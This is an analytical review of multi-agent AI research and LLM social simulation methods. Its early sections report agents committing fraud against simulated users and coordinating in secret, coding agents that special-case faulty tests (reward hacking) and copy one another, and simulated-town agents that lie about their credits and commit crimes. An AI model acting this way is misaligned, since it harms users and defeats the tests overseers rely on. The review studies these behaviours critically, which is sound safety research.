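| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without secret coordination | 35.0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
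| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.0% | 4% |

Claude's fraudsters were slightly more persuasive in private than DeepSeek-R1's, but they reached far fewer victims. DeepSeek-R1's agents posted and commented much more, often under one another's posts, which kept the offers in users' feeds. Letting them coordinate in secret more than doubled the share of users defrauded, which is good evidence that a group can do more harm than its members would separately. (The Llama result is puzzling. If money changes hands only in private conversations, a conversation rate of zero should mean no victims.)

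The benchmark tests whether models can commit fraud and whether they refuse, but not whether they would commit it unprompted. Only Llama-3.1-405B refused often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in 0.3% of cases. The results don't predict how many people would fall for the scams, because the victims were agents running on Qwen-2.5-32B. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of these victims, but 1% when the victims also ran on DeepSeek-V3.

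Percentages can also hide the amount of harm. Ren and colleagues report that ten fraudsters defrauded 12% of 100 users, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500, and conclude that a lower proportion of fraudsters reduces harm. These rates correspond to 12, 15 and 7 victims, so increasing the number of users from 100 to 200 produced more victims even though the rate fell.

Without countermeasures, DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters defrauded 15% of users. The researchers tried three ways to reduce this share. Warning labels on posts and in private chats lowered it to 10%. A monitoring agent that banned suspicious accounts lowered it to 3%, and it banned about three-quarters of the fraudsters and no innocent users. Encouraging all ordinary users to warn one another lowered it to 2%.

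The effect of the labels is uncertain. With the same models and numbers of agents, the population rate without countermeasures ranges from 11% to 18% across the study's experiments, so a fall from 15% to 10% could be chance. The conversation rate also rose slightly with the labels, from 45.8% to 50.0%. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the fraudsters adapted, but the labels may have put off wary users before a private conversation began.

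### How cheating spreads

Ren's fraudsters were told to do harm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents told to follow the rules pick up cheating from each other. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

Each agent receives a programming problem with visible tests, one of which is wrong. For example, if the task is to add two numbers, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits correct code that fails this test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions forbid such special cases in every condition.

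When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the wrong one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later experiments changed one element at a time to find out why. All the figures below come from gpt-5.6-luna, but from different experiments.

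| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no mention of how acceptance works | 6% |
| No cheat, but a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a method that works and a sign that cheating is allowed. The results suggest that both matter. Agents copied rejected cheats, so the method alone has some influence. The sign also seems to have an effect, since 44% cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance, before they had seen any cheat. That sentence may have changed what the agents thought the task-setter wanted, but they still broke a rule that remained in their instructions.

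Warnings worked best before the cheat had been accepted. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest teammate reduced that number to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem, though the effect may not last long. Within the same conversation, 70% of them did so, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

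Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

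On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although their networks also had a planted cheater, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Seeing others cheat may not explain all of the spread on the first problem, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the experiments are most informative about that model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid recommends that safety evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. For coding tests, this would only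 require adding a file to the task.

### Fifteen days in five towns

Vaid's agents had one task and one rule to break, while *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose their own activities in simulated towns for 15 days. The researchers, who work at Emergence AI, a startup that develops AI agents for businesses, set up five towns with ten agents each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each powered the agents in one town, and the fifth town used a mixture of all four models.

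The towns have more than 40 locations, live news and New York's current weather. Agents have more than 120 tools, including ones for hugging, publishing a blog, punching and arson. Each agent has a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and dies if its energy, which runs down constantly, reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by persuading the others that their recent work deserves a grant. At the town hall, they can propose adding laws, tools or residents, or removing an agent, and a proposal passes with 70% support.

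Akkil and colleagues scored each town on eleven indicators. The table gives one measure for each. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes (punches, thefts, arson) | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes cast in favour | 98% | 55–85% | accounts differ | no votes | about 55% |
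| Buildings visited by at least 3 agents | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Standard tools used by at least 3 agents | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Possible relationships declared | 36% | 48% | – | 1% | 38% |
| Inequality of credits (Gini coefficient) | 0.48 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.59 |
| Articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
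| Verified lies | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New tools created | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Grok town died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini town lasted no more than seven because its agents neglected their own survival. It would rank as the second safest town on crime alone, which is a good reason to measure what agents achieve as well as the harm they do.

Some of the figures are uncertain. The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the blog post reports 352. The paper describes approval in the Grok town as high, while Emergence AI puts it between 55% and 85%.

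### Lies that a crime count misses

Akkil and colleagues define "soft violations" as questionable acts that break no explicit rule, such as deception, vote-buying and bribery. To find them, they ran all 70,489 logged actions through a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50. The model flagged 81 actions as deceptive, and the researchers then checked each flag against records of credits, votes and actions.

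The researchers confirmed 39 of the 81 flags as lies. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had some. Another 14 flags were wrong. In one case, the classifier flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft and a fire. The researchers could not check 17 flags, and they set aside 11 from the Claude town because the agents had spread false claims as part of declared experiments.

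This procedure is much better than relying on an LLM judge alone, which would have doubled the number of lies counted. It can still miss lies, because the classifier saw at most 300 characters of each action's details. The check also distinguished offers from completed trades. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns, and no bribes.

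Akkil and colleagues point out that the Claude town had no crimes but the most verified lies. A crime count can therefore miss dishonesty, but the result is weak evidence that Claude agents lie more than others. A lie told to five agents counts five times, and the Claude town's 29 flags come from about six episodes. Its ten agents also had 15 days to lie, while Grok's agents had four.

### What one run per town can show

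Akkil and colleagues say that their results do not support a ranking of models, although the headline of a *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), calls Claude the safest. They ran each set-up several times and report that the general pattern held, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. Each town provides a single observation because its ten agents fight, trade and vote together, so their behaviour is not independent. Figures from every run would show how much the totals vary.

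The models also differ in size and cost, although Akkil and colleagues describe them as matched on cost. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, while the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models are their developers' cheaper versions, so Claude Haiku would have been a closer match.

The agents' instructions also gave them reasons to commit crimes. The prompt lists ways to restore their "influence", one of which is to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as an example, followed by a note that violence is criminal. The arson tool is described as an extreme crime, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role includes "physical confrontations". A model that commits more crimes may therefore be following its role more closely than the law. That is still a safety problem, but a different one from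 agents becoming violent without such prompting.

*Fortune* quotes the simulation's makers but no outside researchers. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* repeats the makers' explanation that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The logs fit this explanation poorly, because agents in the Grok town threw the first punches within hours of the start, and five had committed offences by the end of the first day.

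Akkil and colleagues call a town's voting "healthy" if 55% to 85% of votes are in favour, and describe anything above that as rubber-stamping. They chose these limits themselves. Since a proposal needs 70% to pass, a town could score as healthy while rejecting most of its proposals.

The Claude town, with 98% in favour, was a rubber stamp by this standard, but its voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. The proposer counts as a supporter, and a proposal passes automatically once six others vote for it, so opponents who haven't voted by then are never counted. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so many did not vote on a typical one. The researchers would need every agent's vote on every proposal to know whether the agents were too agreeable.

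Emergence AI also concludes that AI agents need formally verified safety systems, because training alone cannot reliably contain them. The study did not test this. No town had software that blocked crimes, so the study could not compare towns with and without it.

### What the mixed town shows

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole "ecosystem", because the same model behaved differently in different company. They compare offences as a share of all actions:

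| Model | Town of its own | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Retaliation is a simpler explanation. Claude agents in the Claude town might have reacted the same way, but nobody burned down homes there.

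Even the difference between Kade's behaviour in the mixed town and in the Claude town could be chance. Kade committed three offences in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. At the mixed town's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 offences on average, and about one run in four would have none.

Grok's tenfold fall is larger, but the comparison also changes the agents' roles. Grok played all ten roles in its own town. In the mixed town it played the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini played the conflict mediator. Akkil and colleagues reply that offences follow the model more than the role, because the offence rate in Kade's role was 3.6% with Grok and 0.07% with Claude. But agents running the same model also differed. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 offences the paper counted,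 and the third committed three.

The mixed town's crime total rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the company's blog post. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the levelling off may reflect internal restraint, but the curve does not show that the agents learned it.

The mixed town shows that a model that commits no offences among copies of itself can commit them among other models. To test whether the other agents' behaviour caused the offences, researchers could place one Claude agent among nine scripted neighbours, keep its role fixed, and vary only whether the neighbours steal and set fires. They would need to run each version many times. Vaid's experiments have this kind of control but cover a much narrower range of behaviour.

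### Do safety benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, which makes it possible to check whether different tests favour the same models. *AgentHarm* tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. *AgentDojo* and *InjecAgent* test whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and *ODCV-Bench* tests whether they break ethical or legal limits to meet a target.

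To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if their ranks cancel out. The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence of agreement. For *m* rankings, W can be converted into the average correlation between pairs:

average correlation = (*m* × W − 1) / (*m* − 1) = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2

Among the twelve models, those that ranked high on one benchmark tended to rank slightly lower on another, but twelve are too few to establish a general tendency. Because agreement between the benchmarks is low, no single one can certify a model as safe in general. The benchmarks may still be sound, since a model can refuse criminal requests and yet fall for instructions hidden in an email.

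All four benchmarks test single agents, so the result doesn't show whether tests of groups agree. Li and colleagues sorted 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026 by six features: the source of the danger, the realism of the setting, the agent's powers, the scoring method, the level at which harm is judged, and whether usefulness is also measured. Nine test several agents together, including the fraud benchmark. All nine confine agents to a sandbox with limited tools, and six measure only safety, so a group that did nothing would get a perfect score on those six. None of the nine tests how failures cascade from agent to agent. Vaid's experiments and Emergence World, which appeared after the search ended, begin to address this.

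### Studying agent societies in their own right

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that groups of AI agents deserve study for their own sake, and not only as larger collections of agents or as models of human society. They propose four properties that a group needs before it counts as a society:

- Individualised objectives: each agent has interests that it could pursue even against the others or the system. A programming team of planner, coder and reviewer fails this test, because its members serve one shared goal.
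- Rules and governance: a platform or institution determines what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules.
- Autonomy: the agents make the decisions themselves, unlike trading software that executes a fixed strategy.
- Scale and complexity: many agents interact over a long period and produce patterns that cannot be explained one agent at a time.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system fully has all four. In their view, Smallville had too few agents, and they shared cooperative goals. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but outsiders can't tell how much human users steer its agents. By the same standard, Emergence World has separate objectives, laws and considerable autonomy, but only ten agents per town. Vaid's networks are larger, but their agents all work on the same kind of task under rules they cannot change.

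The four properties describe what current tests leave out, but they are less useful as a pass mark because Lee and colleagues set no minimum number of agents or degree of autonomy. They also acknowledge that the causes of a society's behaviour are harder to find when the society is more complex. Vaid could trace cheating to one sentence partly because the agents had little else to do.

Lee and colleagues also argue that safety should be treated as a property of the institutions agents inhabit, not only of single models. Vaid's experiments support this, since the sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when the model stayed the same. The model matters too, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

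## What must a simulation show before its results count as evidence?

Vaid's experiments are direct evidence about the AI agents that took part in them. A simulation of human society uses agents in place of people, so researchers have to give reasons for believing that its results apply to people. They disagree about which reasons are good enough, partly because they want to use simulations for different purposes.

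### Are simulations ready for exploratory work?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, take an optimistic view. They hold that simulated participants are already useful for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead costs little. Complete studies could follow once researchers have dealt with five problems, all of which they consider tractable:

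| Problem | What goes wrong | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Simulated people give answers that are too similar | Add rich personal detail, such as interviews |
| Bias | The model portrays some groups inaccurately | Suggest a person's background through many details instead of a label |
| Sycophancy | The model gives answers that please its user | Have it predict as an expert instead of playing a role |
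| Alienness | Human-looking answers come from processes unlike human thought | Compare fine details as well as overall patterns |
| Generalisation | Accuracy falls in situations unlike past research | Test predictions on new data |

Bias here means inaccuracy, which is not always unfairness. For example, a model trained to avoid stereotypes is biased in this sense if it makes half of its simulated chief executives women, because most real chief executives are still men.

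The main evidence for this optimism is a study by Hewitt and colleagues, who had models predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments in the United States. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.91, compared with 0.84 for laypeople and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. Experts, who forecast only some of the studies, did about as well as GPT-4.

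The laypeople's score suggests that many of these results were easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that Hewitt's team did not report accuracy separately for the results that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful ones for science. GPT-4 also predicted the results as an outside forecaster, so the study provides little evidence about agents that interact. Finally, predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size wrong. For example, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points.

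Overestimated effects are a problem even for exploratory work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

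Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for experiments, 10 of which would show a real effect. At those rates, 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would pass the simulation. About one in ten of the ideas that passed would be good, which is no better than picking at random. The calculation is rough, because both rates are the highest among the models tested and a non-significant result does not prove that an effect is absent. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect might work better. Still, a researcher who wants to screen ideas with simulations should first measure how many bad ones pass.

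A safer exploratory use is to look for weaknesses in a planned study, because this doesn't require the model to be right about people. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman suggests having a model generate odd but plausible data to test whether the researchers' analysis can handle it.

### Why accurate prediction may not be enough

The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that a simulation can't replace human participants by itself, even if it predicts well. It accepts that GPT-4's predictions correlate strongly with real effects, including some from after the model's training data ended. But it argues that the same output can come from the model's training, the prompt's instructions, or interaction between agents, so researchers need an "identification strategy", a way to rule out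 the rival explanations.

Suppose a company tells its staff how many colleagues have joined the pension scheme, and membership rises from 40% to 60%. A simulation of the company shows the same rise. The model may have read about similar schemes and reproduced the usual result. The personas may describe the agents as eager to fit in. Or agents who joined may have persuaded others in conversation. Two further runs could separate these explanations:

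| What caused the rise | Original run | Run without conversations | Run with neutral personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Personas | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Conversations | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The difference matters if the company wants to know what would happen when staff work from home and rarely talk. If conversations caused the rise, it would disappear. If the training data or the personas caused it, the simulation would still show 60%. The original match with reality gives no reason to prefer one forecast over the other. (The example is simplified, because several causes could operate together.)

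*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests a proposed mechanism by intervening on it, then checks whether the effect holds across models and wordings. It also checks whether the agents' recorded actions occur in the order the mechanism implies.

These tests show what caused the result in the simulation, but real staff might have joined for another reason. Perhaps the number reassured them and they never discussed it. To find out, the company would have to vary the conditions for real staff too, for example by comparing teams that work together with teams that work apart.

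The identification argument is convincing when researchers want to use simulations to replace participants or explain their behaviour. It is weaker when they want a forecast for familiar conditions, because a good record of past forecasts may be enough, and the paper itself accepts using simulations to generate forecasts and hypotheses. An ordinary experiment doesn't reveal the mechanism behind its result either, but it still counts as evidence because its participants are people, often from the population the researchers want to study. Simulated staff aren't people, so researchers need another reason to expect the result to apply to real staff.

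### Rules, timing and who sees what

A simulation can go wrong even when its agents are realistic. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Yiming Li and Dacheng Tao argue that the environment often shapes a group's behaviour as much as its members do. The same people may behave differently under another voting rule, moderation policy or recommendation algorithm.

They describe a simulation as a repeated sequence. A visibility rule determines what each agent observes, and a scheduler selects the agents that act. Those agents act, their mental states change, and the environment changes in response. The action of agent *i* at time *t* is a random draw

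*a<sub>i,t</sub>* ~ *P<sub>i</sub>*( · | *o<sub>i,t</sub>*, *m<sub>i,t</sub>*)

where *o* is what the agent observes, *m* is its mental state, including beliefs and memory, and *P* is the way the language model turns these into behaviour. Tests of individual agents mostly examine *P*. Even if *P* were perfect, the agents would behave unrealistically if the code gave them the wrong observations.

Starting conditions can cause this. Researchers often announce an event by adding it to every agent's prompt, so the whole population learns of it at once. In the pension example, every agent would learn how many colleagues had joined, while many real employees would never open the email. The simulation could overstate the effect even if each agent reacted as an informed employee would.

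Li and Tao support their case by argument, but an experiment in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such settings can matter. It tested whether agents on a simulated social network are more active when an algorithm selects the posts they see than when posts appear in chronological order. Each agent could take at most 12 actions per episode, and the type of feed made no meaningful difference.

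Agents in the simulation by Sarangi's team initially came close to the action limit with every feed, so any difference between feeds was hard to see. When the team raised the limit to 20, agents averaged 16.91 actions with one of the algorithms and 15.60 with the chronological feed. But both figures are implausibly high for people who see only ten posts. Prompts that encouraged more realistic behaviour cut activity to as few as two actions, and the differences between feeds shrank or disappeared. Depending on the action limit and the prompt, a researcher could have concluded that the algorithm increases activity or that it has no effect.

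Li and Tao criticise the view, which they attribute to Anthis and colleagues, that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic groups by themselves. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because most of the evidence Anthis and colleagues discuss concerns participants who answer alone. Li and Tao also respond to the objection that explicit rules for the environment would bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models. They argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and code, where they are harder to find, and the experiment with the action limit supports this argument.

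### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

For surveys and experiments on individuals, researchers can measure a simulation's error and correct for it. Hullman and colleagues contrast this statistical calibration with the more common "heuristic" validation, in which a researcher shows that simulated and real answers agree in some studies, then trusts the simulation in a related study for which no human data exist.

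The rule of thumb can fail even when the errors are small. Suppose two political groups both donate $50 on average, and a model predicts $52 for one and $48 for the other. The average error is zero, but the simulation shows a false $4 difference between the groups. In a test by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

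Calibration requires a sample of real people. The model predicts the answers of those same people, and also the answers of a much larger group from the same population. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

corrected average = *H* − λ × (*S*<sub>same</sub> − *S*<sub>large</sub>)

Here *H* is the average of the real answers, *S*<sub>same</sub> is the average simulated answer for the same people, and *S*<sub>large</sub> is the average simulated answer for the larger group. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the simulation gets.

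Suppose 52% of 200 randomly chosen residents support a new bus lane. The model predicts 60% support among those 200 and 64% among 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected figure is 52 − (60 − 64) = 56%. The model overstated support by 8 points among the people whose answers are known, so the method subtracts 8 points from the model's 64% prediction. With λ = 0.5 the result is 54%, and with λ = 0 it is the survey result of 52%. Researchers choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a useless model gets almost no weight.

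This method avoids systematic error even if the model predicts badly, as long as the human sample is large enough and represents the same population, and the model did not train on its answers. But a bad model adds little information. With a very large simulated group and the best λ, the calibrated estimate is as precise as one from

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people, where *n* is the number of real participants and *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers. A correlation of 0.20, which Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, would make 200 people worth about 208. Doubling the effective sample would take a correlation of about 0.71.

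Published gains from adding simulated responses to human data are small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another team started from 100 human survey responses and gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who already have enough human data to measure the model's error may not need the simulated responses.

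Calibration is harder to apply to a simulated society. The method assumes independent observations, but each simulated town provides only one, however many agents it has, as in Emergence World. To correct a result about polarisation, researchers would need results from many real groups. They can collect these for a short laboratory game but could hardly do so for a town.

For games, Hullman and colleagues describe a workable alternative that Manning and Horton used. Researchers define a fixed set of games in advance, for instance by varying the number of players and the size of the payoffs, and then have people play a random sample of them. The model's accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the games. The estimate doesn't extend to games outside the set.

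### Four proposed standards

Several groups want to make checks like these routine. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, by Puelma Touzel and colleagues, calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation methods. *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard* proposes statistical checks on what researchers can infer from a simulation's output. *ODD+LLM*, by Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), proposes a format for describing simulations. EASE, the system that Sarangi and colleagues used to study feeds, divides a simulator into parts that researchers can change separately.

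| Proposal | What it would catch | What it would miss | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks and open data | Success on tests that researchers picked to suit their own simulation | Failures in situations that no benchmark covers | Public benchmarks such as SILICA exist, but the field has not agreed on a common set |
| Probabilistic calibration | Estimates that are too confident or that the data cannot support | A simulator that is wrong about people | One later study runs similar checks |
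| ODD+LLM | Undocumented choices in prompts and code | Poor choices that researchers document fully | Its authors' own experiment |
| EASE | Results that depend on one part of the simulator | Errors common to every version tested | Its authors' three case studies |

Probabilistic calibration tests whether a method's uncertainty estimates are accurate. It has little in common with the correction for survey answers, despite the similar name. Suppose researchers want to use agents' choices to estimate the share of cooperators in a population. They pick a share at random, such as 30%, simulate a population with that share, and check whether their method recovers it. They repeat this many times. If the uncertainty estimates are accurate, the method's 90% ranges should contain the true share in about 90% of the trials.

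A small demonstration with 25 agents shows why a calibration check is useful. The total variation distance between the agents' observed strategies and the true mixture fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100. At a higher temperature, the distance was 0.057 even though the results had settled. A researcher who only ran that simulation for longer would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The calibration check would have revealed the problem, because it failed by a wide margin at that temperature.

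*Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026) describes similar checks on a simulator before its researchers apply the simulator to real data. They state that passing shows only that their method can recover known values from their own simulator. A simulator that models society unrealistically could also pass.

ODD+LLM extends ODD, the usual template for describing agent-based models. In ODD, researchers write down each agent's rules, but an LLM agent has no such rules. ODD+LLM adds five blocks covering the agent's architecture, its persona, the model settings, each call to the model, and validation. For each call, researchers record how the code builds the prompt, how it extracts an action, and what it does with an unreadable answer. Recording that last item would have drawn attention to the code in SILICA's naming game that replaced unreadable answers with the first name on the list.

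Downes and colleagues rebuilt Ashery's naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to show how much one detail of a prompt can affect the results. The original prompt had the model predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, the rebuilt populations settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as a player, they did so in all 20, about three times as fast. The original paper did mention the observer, so the new format would help only by making such details harder to overlook, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

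The same team reviewed 28 published simulations and found that 77% of the details about building prompts and interpreting answers were at least partly missing. No paper fully described its main call to the model. On a scale from 0 to 2, descriptions of that call averaged 1.00 in papers that made claims about mechanisms and 0.72 in papers that drew conclusions about policy. Policy simulations may score lower because they are more complex. One person also rated all the papers, so the gap may not be reliable. If it is real, it would be worrying, because policy studies are the most likely to affect people and poor descriptions make them harder to reproduce.

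EASE separates the environment, the agents, the engine that runs the simulation, and the evaluation. A study file links each hypothesis to the parts researchers change and the parts they hold fixed. To test this approach, Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation. In one type of network, polarisation rose by 0.590, almost the same as the original 0.584.

They then changed the parts one at a time. In a version modelled on Twitter, neighbours' opinions correlated at 0.41 when agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but at −0.11 on Qwen3.5-4B. The echo chamber therefore depended on the model, which they could not have learned from the successful reproduction alone. Sarangi and colleagues warn that users can still write prompts that give away the desired result, even if they arrange the parts neatly.

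Any standard will be hard to adopt widely because, according to Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, the field is growing too fast. They report that a search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. ODD+LLM may have an advantage because many modellers already use ODD, and one LLM platform generates simulations from ODD descriptions.

### Where human data are still needed

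A simulation could satisfy probabilistic calibration, ODD+LLM and EASE without any comparison with people. Under ODD+LLM, researchers must report whether they made one, but they can report that they did not. The TRAILS audit card from Ye and colleagues also concerns robustness, not human likeness. By contrast, Bin Tareaf's three-tier ladder requires a match with human results for its top grade, and Larooij and Törnberg want human evidence about the specific mechanism or outcome under study.

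For studies of AI agents themselves, good descriptions and tests of each component may be enough, provided the agents tested resemble the ones people will use. A company that plans to run its agents on Qwen learns little from an echo chamber that appears only with GPT-4o-mini.

When agents stand in for people, researchers can get strong evidence by registering a simulation's predictions before they collect human data. Anthis and colleagues recommended this in 2025, along with collecting forecasts from human experts, but had not seen anyone do it. The pension company could publish its simulated results, ask experts and ordinary employees for forecasts, and then run the trial in several offices. The simulation's correct predictions would be the strongest evidence in offices where the employees had guessed wrong.
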